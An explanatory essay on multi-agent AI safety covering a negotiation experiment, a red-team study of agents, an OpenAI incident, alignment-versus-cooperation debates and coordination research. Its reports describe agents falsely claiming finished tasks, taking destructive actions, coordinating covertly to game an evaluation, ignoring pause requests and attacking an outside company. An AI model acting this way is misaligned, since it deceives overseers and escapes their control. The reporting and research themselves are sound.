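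Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market with a median price of $12. One broken folding bike, with the same owner and buyer, went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices or its chance of a sale.

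The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, so their satisfaction may not be typical. The price differences are stronger evidence because Anthropic assigned the models at random.

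This comparison was possible only because Anthropic ran the same week four times, which is impossible in an ordinary market. In a real market, a person whose agent sells a bike for $38 never finds out that it could have sold for $65. Project Deal also shows how much a short set of instructions leaves out, since one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Of the three tiers, the market fell under singular governance because Anthropic controlled every agent. But agents controlled by one organisation can still have different interests. This market had 69 principals, and in each sale the buyer and seller wanted different prices.

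### Agents of Chaos

Anthropic's market was orderly, and its participants had little reason to cheat. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what would go wrong if people tried to cause trouble. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents on two servers on the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual computer, a lasting memory and an email account, and could change its own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them.

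Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases and report at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash was supposed to serve its owner, who was someone else. It had no tool for deleting an email, and after the researcher had twice approved a more drastic option, it reset its email program. The reset damaged the owner's property and cut off Ash's access to its mail, and Ash had not reliably confirmed that the secret was gone.

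In another case, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but Kozobarich points out that their method was poor. Both relied on the same sign of a person's identity, which an attacker might have compromised, and they then treated their agreement as a second check.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but it was not meant to measure how often. Its conditions were unusually permissive. For security, OpenClaw advises against letting several people use an agent at once or giving strangers direct access to its chat channels. Shapira and colleagues set that advice aside because they expected agents in public use to meet hostile strangers anyway. They also gave the agents unrestricted control of their virtual computers.

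People started most of the agents' actions in the study, although OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for things to do. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work on their own. The group formed largely because people put their agents on the same chat server.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

Five months later, a much larger group formed among agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other. On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, each with its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation organisation METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files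 in under a week, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The message board began with one agent's request for help. Agents in separate environments could reach a common internal service, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The attack did not help the agents, because they were trying to evade a check that OpenAI's scorer did not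 make.

The group developed a division of labour. The agent that started the board passed its work to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent became a coordinator. While active, the coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator. The news site Axios called the result "a sprawling hierarchy" in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). That phrase may make the group sound tidier than it was, since OpenAI also found agents disrupting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

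OpenAI governed all of these agents and the systems they ran on, so the incident began under singular governance, where control should be easiest. But people can do little with authority over a system if they do not know what is happening in it. Agents had first left messages for one another during training in May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize its significance. Their repairs incidentally erased the original board, and agents built another soon after testing resumed.

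Tomašev and colleagues were writing about trading, but their two questions are also useful here. OpenAI intended to keep each agent isolated, but the agents found ways to reach both one another and the internet. The result was an emergent group with a permeable boundary.

METR's evidence has limits. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the communication between the agents under study was also missing. The numbers are therefore approximate, and the account of motive depends on interpreting what the agents under study wrote as they worked. The test also differed from ordinary commercial use because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and never meant to release the main model.

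The agents that joined were not a random sample either. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Even so, he also cites a UK AI Security Institute report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. OpenAI believes its own agents' habit of making contact came from training models to work together, but nobody had asked these agents to form a group.

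### Whether these groups are really multi-agent systems

Some specialists would say that many products described as multi-agent do not deserve the name. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that much of the work on groups of language models has borrowed the vocabulary of the older field of multi-agent systems without its principles. Michael Wooldridge, a co-author of the paper and a leading figure in that field, recalls in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that the field's original image was a team of experts solving a problem that none could solve alone. The field later broadened to cover whatever happens when several AI systems interact.

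La Malfa and colleagues say that many such systems lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. In their slides for the paper, they add that cooperation is often scripted or directed by an orchestrator, when it should come from abilities such as negotiating or reasoning about what others intend. The environment is usually only text, and agents typically take turns instead of acting whenever they have reason to. They fear that researchers will waste time on problems the older field has already dealt with, and they ask for more precise terms.

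This describes many commercial systems well. Reid and colleagues found that some customer-service products pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist and often have only one agent active at a time. Moonshot's orchestrator, described earlier, fits the description less clearly because it learned when to delegate, but its subagents still do only the work it gives them.

The 2026 cases fit the critique less well. Project Deal's agents negotiated without a fixed protocol, which is social interaction in the ordinary sense, though Anthropic's software chose whose turn it was. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had real files and email accounts and could act at different times, but they showed little autonomy. The July group, which OpenAI was trying to prevent, meets more of the requirements than either and is the clearest example of what the older field means by a multi-agent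 system. Its members worked at the same time without a common schedule, asked for and offered help, divided up tasks and developed conventions for telling one another to wait or stop, all through a shared service that recorded what they had done.

This shows that the label "multi-agent" is a poor guide to where the behaviour will appear. It doesn't refute La Malfa and colleagues, who were writing in 2025 about systems that people had designed and labelled as multi-agent, but their standard is too strict for deciding which deployments need attention. The two calendar assistants described earlier have no real social abilities, but they still interfere with each other.

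The critique by La Malfa and colleagues is more useful for diagnosing why groups of agents fail. They find that reasoning about other agents is missing, and in the AI Village, no agent checked what o3 knew before looking for its list. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, including agents withholding information and failing to ask for clarification.

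## Whether aligning each AI with its own user is enough

Even if every developer solved alignment, so that each AI agent did exactly what its principal wanted, the agents could still produce a result that all of their principals dislike. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows how. Suppose two users each have an agent play a single round for them, with instructions to win its own user as many points as possible. Both agents understand and follow their instructions, so both defect, and the users get 2 points in total instead of the 6 they would have got from mutual cooperation.

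A better-aligned agent would not have helped either user, because once the other agent has defected, cooperating gets the user 0 instead of 1. Each user can therefore be satisfied with their own agent's choice but unhappy with the outcome.

Few people dispute that AI agents can each serve their own user well and still reach an outcome that is worse for all the users. They disagree about how much this matters for capable AI systems, which can talk, sign contracts and appeal to courts, and so need not stay stuck in a one-round game. An agent that served its user well would look for a way to avoid the bad outcome. AI safety researchers have been divided since 2020 over whether such agents would find one without separate research on cooperation.

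### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues use the term *vertical* coordination for the problem of aligning an agent with its principal. The principal has priority, and the aim is for the agent's goals to match what the principal intends. If this succeeds completely, the two have no conflict, which makes their relationship an edge case among cooperation problems. If it fails, alignment researchers turn to methods of control, which make the human's preferences prevail anyway. *Horizontal* coordination is the problem among several principals whose preferences all count. Making each agent obey its own principal cannot solve this problem, because the principals want different things. Dafoe and colleagues think research on the vertical problem gives too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

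They also expect AI agents to take over more of the horizontal work. At present, two drivers at a junction may use a wave to settle who goes first. Two fully self-driving cars would have to settle it between themselves, although the interests at stake would still be their passengers'.

Critch and Krueger (2020) draw a related distinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examines how technical AI research could reduce the risk of human extinction. They classify delegation to AI by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved.

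| | **One AI system** | **Several AI systems** |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or organisation** | *Single/single*: one user and a chatbot | *Single/multi*: a firm running a team of coding agents |
| **Several people or organisations** | *Multi/single*: housemates sharing one assistant | *Multi/multi*: the buyers and sellers in Project Deal, each with an agent |

Horizontal problems belong to the bottom row. They can arise with a single AI system, since the housemates may want their assistant to do incompatible things. A case in the top right cell can involve many agents without any horizontal problem in Dafoe and colleagues' sense. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is an example, since all the agents worked for one company and better alignment with that company would have prevented it.

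Critch and Krueger worry about the order in which researchers solve these problems. Progress on single/single delegation makes AI systems more useful, so companies deploy more of them sooner. That could bring about a multi/multi world before anyone has prepared for it.

### The principal-agent proposal

Economists have studied the vertical problem for decades as the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes applying this theory to groups of AI agents in which a supervisor hands out subtasks and combines the results. The supervisor may itself be an AI agent.

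The theory distinguishes two kinds of information the principal can lack. In *moral hazard*, or hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does after it takes the job. In *adverse selection*, or hidden information, the agent knows something about itself beforehand that the principal does not, as a seller knows whether a used car is sound. *Agency loss* is the resulting gap between what the principal intended and what happens.

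Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine. A worker can work hard or shirk, and the owner sees only whether the mine has a good result, worth $2,000, or a bad one, worth $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good result from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the worker gains nothing from the extra effort and shirks, so the owner pays the lowest possible wage, which is zero in the example, and expects a profit of $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a good result and nothing for a bad one, hard work raises the worker's expected pay from about $33 to about $67. If that increase makes up for the effort, the worker works hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433 without the owner needing to see the effort.

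Much of this carries over to AI agents. A supervisor doesn't see everything in a subagent's context and can't predict the subagent's behavior from its parameters. The subagent's explanation of an answer may also differ from the reasoning that produced it. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which is a hidden action whatever the cause. Rauba and colleagues suggest monitoring and rewards for results where the problem is hidden action, and stronger screening where it is hidden information.

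The second condition, conflicting goals, is harder to establish. The miner's bonus works because the miner wants money, but it is less clear what a deployed language model wants, if anything. As evidence of conflicting goals, Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which models acted against instructions, including some simulations where a model learned that it was about to be replaced. A subagent may also report a false result by mistake, which a bonus won't prevent.

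The main limitation for the horizontal problem is that their definition of the system has one principal, a set of subagents and a single combined outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma between two users, neither could have got more from their own agent given what the other one did, so by that standard the agency loss is zero and leaves out the missing 4 points. Or suppose two gold mines draw on the same underground stream, and digging hard in one floods the other. A contract that gets each worker to dig hard solves each owner's vertical problem but makes the horizontal one worse.

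The economic tools are not limited to one principal, however. The proposal draws on *mechanism design*, the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested parties produce a desired result. In its notation, party *i* receives

vᵢ = uᵢ(x, θᵢ) + mᵢ

where x is the outcome, θᵢ is what the party privately knows, uᵢ is how much it values the outcome given that knowledge, and mᵢ is a payment or penalty. The designer chooses how the outcome and the payments depend on what the parties report. Rauba and colleagues note that the designer can be a government agency, which could in principle write rules for both mines. The planner's fine on defection, mentioned earlier, is a simple example of such a penalty. But somebody must have authority over every party, and in what Reid and colleagues call open environments nobody does.

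### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models both problems together. In a delegation game, several principals each delegate their choices to an agent, and the agents play against one another. The principals can do badly because an agent does not act as its principal would like (a failure of *control*) or because the agents do not work well together (a failure of *cooperation*). Each failure can come from a lack of alignment, where the players have different preferences, or a lack of capability, where they are bad at satisfying their preferences. The paper shows, in theory and in experiments, how these factors determine the principals' welfare and how to estimate the factors from limited observations of play.

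A simple inequality conveys how the two kinds of failure add up. Let W be the sum of the users' payoffs from an outcome. Let Ŵ be the sum of the agents' scores for the same outcome, according to whatever goals the agents really have. Suppose that these two sums never differ by more than ε. Then

W(best) − W(actual) ≤ [Ŵ(best) − Ŵ(actual)] + 2ε

The left side is what the users lose. The bracket is how far the agents fall short of the best joint result by their own standards, and 2ε is the most that misalignment can add. The factor of 2 is there because the agents may both undervalue the best outcome and overvalue the one they choose. In the prisoner's dilemma with loyal agents, ε is 0 and the bracket is 6 − 2 = 4, so the whole loss comes from the failure to cooperate, and better alignment would not reduce it.

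The inequality gives only an upper limit, and some kinds of misalignment help. If each agent also counts the other user's points, with a weight *a* between 0 and 1, then against a cooperator it scores 3 + 3*a* by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Against a defector, it scores 5*a* by cooperating and 1 + *a* by defecting. Below *a* = 1/4, both agents defect and the users get 2 points in total. Above *a* = 2/3, both cooperate and the users get 6. In between, if neither agent randomises, one cooperates and the other defects, and the defector's user gets all 5 points.

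So two users may be better off with agents that are not entirely loyal, but neither user would choose such an agent alone. A user with a fully considerate agent gets 0 when the other user's agent is loyal, while two users with loyal agents get 1 each. Choosing an agent therefore has the same payoffs as the original game, and each user does better with the loyal one. A regulator, or a single developer supplying both users, could solve this by making both agents considerate, but a developer competing for customers might find that difficult.

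### The case for separate work on cooperation

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) makes the best-known argument that alignment alone may not be enough. "Multipolar" means that several powerful AI systems or their owners share the world. Critch imagines a *production web*, which begins when companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that hold back lose business to their automated competitors. The automated firms begin trading mainly with one another, too fast for people to follow. Their goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that the firms are doing harm. By the time people realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

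Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks automating themselves to keep up. The ending is the same each time because competitive pressure pushes events in the same direction no matter who takes each step. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one system or company might leave the larger process intact.

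The post describes both changing what AI systems prefer and reducing the competition between them as valuable and "arguably necessary". *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), which ranked research areas the year before, was more critical of alignment, calling contributions to it "generally unhelpful to existential safety".

Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, draws on the study of war and bargaining to examine cooperation and conflict involving AI powerful enough to transform society. It discusses how a party whose power is growing may be unable to make a promise that others will believe. Clifton notes that this can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts and can divide what they are fighting over.

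In an invented example, states A and B dispute territory that yields an income of 100 a year for the next two years. They can divide each year's income as they like, or fight once, at a cost of 10 to each side, with the winner keeping all the income from then on. A would have an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 20% chance next year, because B is growing stronger. If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If A waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 30 next year, because B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting next year and would not accept less. That total of 130 is less than 150, so A attacks now, and B can expect only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30.

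Both states would have preferred a deal that gave A all of this year's income and 55 of next year's, leaving B with 45. But next year B would do better by breaking the deal, and A knows it. If each state had a perfectly loyal AI adviser, A's adviser would be right to recommend the attack unless it could find a way to bind B to the deal.

Because of concerns like these, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, wants developers to design the most powerful systems to be more cooperative. It thinks almost everyone who cares about the long-run future has reason to agree.

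### Replies from alignment researchers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Critch in the comments on the 2020 post. He argued that if developers can align one AI system with one person, there are some natural ways to extend the benefit to many people. In his view, firms and governments can use aligned AI much as individuals do, and AI systems that represent individuals can deal with one another in markets or democracies. Aligned systems might also "help us negotiate or draft agreements".

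A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma for the two loyal agents. Suppose each agent has a third move, which is to sign an agreement. If both sign, both must cooperate. If only one signs, the agreement is void and that agent defects. Signing never gives an agent fewer points than defecting, and it gives 3 points instead of 1 when the other agent also signs. Two agents that care only about their own users therefore have good reason to sign, and the users get the full 6 points between them. The agents need no goodwill towards each other, but something has to enforce the agreement. B's promise in the territorial dispute fails because nothing enforces it.

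Christiano considered improving institutions directly one of the most important things anyone could do for the world, and did not say that alignment would take care of everything. But Christiano thought computer scientists were not the best people to improve institutions. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not make society healthier by default and might speed up its destruction. Critch wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

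In the comments on the production web story, Christiano thought the firms were plainly misaligned, because an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would warn the board where the competition was leading. If food and oxygen were running out, he argued, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Critch answered that by then the board would have told the AI to stop checking in, because regular meetings made the company too slow. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but none would manage to arrange it. Christiano replied that keeping the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what it really wants is a central example of misalignment.

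Part of this disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and objects to treating very good alignment as perfect. A system that preserves 99.99% of what people value at each step preserves almost nothing after a million steps. Another participant suggested that the real disagreement was about how much effort the check-ins take. On this view, if a few people could do a check-in in a couple of days, the AI was nearly aligned and competition caused the harm, but if a check-in took about as much effort as training the system, the AI had been badly misaligned all along.

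Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much firms that look after people lose to competitors. Christiano thought the loss was small. By his rough estimate, if most investors saved 99% of their income and one saved 95%, spending the rest on human needs, that investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is nearer a third.) Critch feared instead that the parts of each society devoted to production might cooperate across borders better than the societies themselves did, and gradually take over. Christiano asked for an example and did not find the answers convincing, since an American firm that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would fall behind one that sold them.

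Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted that AI systems aligned with different users might interact badly and that better design might prevent it, but argued that people with aligned AI could hand that design problem to the AI. Carl Shulman argued on political grounds that governments would have both the motive and the means to stop a catastrophe if their AI advisers honestly warned them of it. A few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks.

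Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on alignment research, took a more moderate position than the others. He thought that the production web story required both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that fixing either would make it much less plausible. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that one more technical researcher would do more good by working on alignment, but that the researcher's own interests probably mattered more than the difference between the topics. Unlike Christiano and Kosoy, he did not argue in his comment that aligned AI would itself take on the work of cooperation.

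### What each side has to assume

These critics doubted that the problem remaining after each AI is aligned with its own user called for a separate programme of technical research, though none claimed that such alignment guarantees a good result for the group. Their view depends on AI systems being aligned well enough to give their users unwelcome news about the long run, and on users listening. It also depends on someone being able to enforce the agreements that the systems draft, and on the systems becoming good at solving cooperation problems before those problems do lasting damage.

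Critch's view depends on buyers accepting systems that are somewhat less than fully aligned, and on carelessness bringing an advantage quickly enough to matter. The first seems likely, since people already use imperfect agents, but the second is more doubtful. A reviewer who otherwise admired Critch's post objected that its stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, even though large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. Critch's view also depends on the cooperation research people do today remaining useful once much more capable AI can do the same research.

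On this last point, Dafoe and colleagues have a good argument for starting early. Cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms and protocols already adopted, and a poor one can be hard to replace once everybody relies on it. The argument has grown stronger since 2021, because agents already trade and exchange messages over common protocols, and nobody waited for aligned AI to design the institutions first. The unequal prices in Project Deal also qualify the idea that AI will help its users bargain, because it may help some at the expense of others.

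The deployment of these agents doesn't settle the larger disagreement. Many of the failures described in the previous section were vertical, including the disclosure of secrets to strangers and the evasion of OpenAI's controls. The experiments by Piche and colleagues provide clearer evidence of horizontal failure, because each model learned to pursue exactly the reward it was given and all of them drifted towards mutual defection. But those models could not sign contracts, the remedy Christiano had in mind.

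By 2026 Shah was directing research at Google DeepMind on the safety and alignment of AGI, or AI with roughly human-level general abilities. In June the company and several partners announced a fund for research on groups of agents. "There just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet," Shah said in MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* (2026), adding that the funders would like there to be one. Shah compared groups of agents to human institutions, which can accomplish things no individual can. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), described the previous decade's work as focused on individual models. In November, Bariach and Law's essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) argued more bluntly that building well-behaved AI one model at a time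 is not enough.

Shah's remarks are consistent with the earlier guess, which was about where one more researcher would help most in 2021, so they aren't necessarily a concession to Critch. They also concern different risks. According to MIT Technology Review, Shah and James Fox of the philanthropic foundation Schmidt Sciences mostly had in mind larger versions of existing online harms, such as scams, cyberattacks and *prompt injection*, in which someone feeds an agent malicious instructions. Prompt injection is a vertical failure, because the agent ends up serving the attacker instead of its user. A scam may involve no alignment failure, since an agent that defrauds strangers on its owner's orders is doing what its owner wants. Contracts between willing parties offer little protection here, because the victim never agreed to take part.

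## How training partners shape an agent's behaviour after release

Two agents can fail to cooperate even when their users want the same thing, if the agents have learned different ways of doing the same job. An agent learns to work with the partners its developer supplies in training, but after release it meets agents that someone else trained.

Researchers measure this problem by comparing an agent's score in *self-play*, where it plays with a copy of itself or with partners from its own training, to its score in *cross-play*, where it plays with agents trained separately. The goal of doing well in cross-play without practising together first is called *zero-shot coordination*. Most of the work uses games in which all players share one payoff, so a gap between the two scores comes from misunderstanding rather than a conflict of interest.

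### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9. Apart from the rewards, the levers have no features that the players could use to agree on one.

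An agent that learns by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0. A second developer's agent does the same, but nothing in the game favours any one of the nine over the others, so the chance that both agents settled on the same lever is only one in nine, and their expected score as a pair is about 0.11. Neither developer could have seen this problem from their own agent's perfect self-play score.

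*Other-play*, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, relabels the nine equal levers at random for each player in every training game. One player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7, so the agent can't rely on its partner to make the same arbitrary choice. Suppose the agent chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine. With a relabelled copy of itself, it can expect

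0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

The first term covers games in which both players choose the odd lever. The second covers games in which both choose among the other nine and match one time in nine. The total is 0.11 when p is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when p is 1. An agent trained with other-play therefore picks the odd lever, and so does any partner trained the same way. The odd lever would be the best choice even if its reward were only 0.12, because guessing among the other nine gives an average reward of 1/9, or about 0.11.

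In general, self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π₁, π₂), where J is the expected payoff and π₁ and π₂ are what the policy does as first and second player. Other-play maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and E is the average over all such relabellings.

Other-play requires the developer to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged, which is easy for levers and much harder for a busy road junction. It also requires the other developers to use the same method, though they no longer have to agree on a lever. An other-play agent that meets a self-play agent in the lever game gets nothing, because the other-play agent always chooses the odd lever and the self-play agent never does. Hu and colleagues accept this need for agreement, and define their problem as finding the learning rule that independent designers should agree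 on.

### Hanabi, and a gap that nearly closed

Researchers usually test these methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players build coloured stacks of cards in order, but they can see everyone's cards except their own. They can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank, so good players use each hint to convey more than its literal meaning. Agents that learn by self-play invent private codes for this. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner, from a different training run, took the hint to mean "play your second card".

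The leading self-play method of the time scored 23.97 with its own partner and 2.52 in cross-play. Relabelling the colours, as other-play does, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a training task in which the agent predicts which of its cards it can play raised it to 22.07. Scores with their own partners stayed at about 24. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots, averaging 15.75 with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The trial was small, but both bots played the same 20 decks, and the other-play bot did better on 15 and worse on 3.

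Adding a third player made coordination harder. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 in three-player self-play but 17.36 in cross-play. The paper introduced a method that trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so the agent reads no hidden meaning into them.

A much simpler change has since almost removed the gap between self-play and cross-play. Reinforcement learning often includes a small bonus for *entropy*, or randomness in the agent's choices, to keep the agent exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised the weight on this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. After training, they had each agent always take its most likely action. In two-player Hanabi, cross-play rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play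 fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. With five players, raising the weight and modifying the network increased cross-play from 0.32 to 23.59, while self-play fell from 24.09 to 23.73.

They also proved that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised learner reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. Roughly, a private code helps little when the partner often acts at random, so the agents never develop one.

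Training with high entropy may still produce a poor policy, as a second toy game shows. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off for free, give up points to show Bob the animal, or quit for a guaranteed 1 point. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so strangers who rely on the light can expect to score 0 on average. If Alice has to give up 3 points to show the animal, a right guess leaves the pair with 7, and high-entropy training leads her to show it. If she has to give up 8, a right guess leaves them with 2, which is still better than quitting. But the training then leads her to quit, because Bob acts partly at random during training and may guess wrong even after seeing the animal.

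Each of these cross-play scores comes from one team running its own code several times, whereas real developers would each write their own version. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects scores. They built 22 versions of other-play for the card game Yokai, varying details such as the network design and learning rate, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. The small gap is reassuring, but the study covers only one game and one method.

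### Partners who learned in a different way

Agents that play almost perfectly with agents of the same kind can still play very badly with other partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on records of human games, and with a bot that players wrote to follow a published set of human conventions.

| How the agent learned | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With bots trained on human games | With the convention-following bot |
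|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, with the conventions described in writing | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

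High entropy solved the problem Forkel and colleagues were addressing, but it did not improve play with human-like partners. Cross-play between agents trained separately with the same method is a necessary but weak test of how well an agent will play with other partners.

The results in the last three rows rely on coding agents. A language model gets the rules, a GPU and two hours to write a program that plays the game. It improves the program by watching it play with itself, although it is told to make the program do well with partners developed by others. The language model's parameters don't change, and the finished program plays without the model. Written conventions made a large difference when the partner was the bot that follows them, which scores 21.05 with itself. In the last row, a neural network learned from self-play with a penalty for departing from the program's choices, which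 gave it the program's conventions and far more practice.

Coding agents did even better in *Overcooked V2*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one layout, where the players have to work out a convention as they go, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 when paired with themselves and −81 when paired with one another. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 and 172. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together. This may be partly because the models have read similar material. Memory of the game seems unlikely to explain it, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts and its programs still beat every earlier method.

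When Chirra and colleagues instead asked the models to maximise self-play, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a *larger* gap between self-play and cross-play. More ability makes an agent better at whichever kind of play its developer asks for.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, got a less encouraging result with mostly older models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. They had language models play a version of the cat and dog game in which showing the animal guaranteed a payoff of 5. Most pairs of different models did much worse than that. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each model's reasoning described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Newer models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol chose to show the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

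GPT-5.6 Sol did well at Overcooked, so the two papers appear to conflict. The most likely explanation is that the coding agents had time to experiment. Hayler and colleagues asked for each move, or for a whole program, in a single attempt. The coding agents could test and revise their work, and Chirra and colleagues found that their results depended on doing so. An assistant that meets an unfamiliar agent in the middle of a negotiation is closer to the situation Hayler and colleagues tested.

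Language models can also use words to coordinate, but this gives them more to disagree about. In one version of the lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff of 1.01, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers agree on a short written principle and put it in every agent's prompt. Their principle is to avoid any choice that depends on an arbitrary convention. When the models chose their own moves, it reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But it made agents too cautious to try building a convention in games where they could have developed one during play.

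### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

The tests so far involve shared payoffs, but deployed agents often have mixed motives. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, covers both kinds of situation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250.

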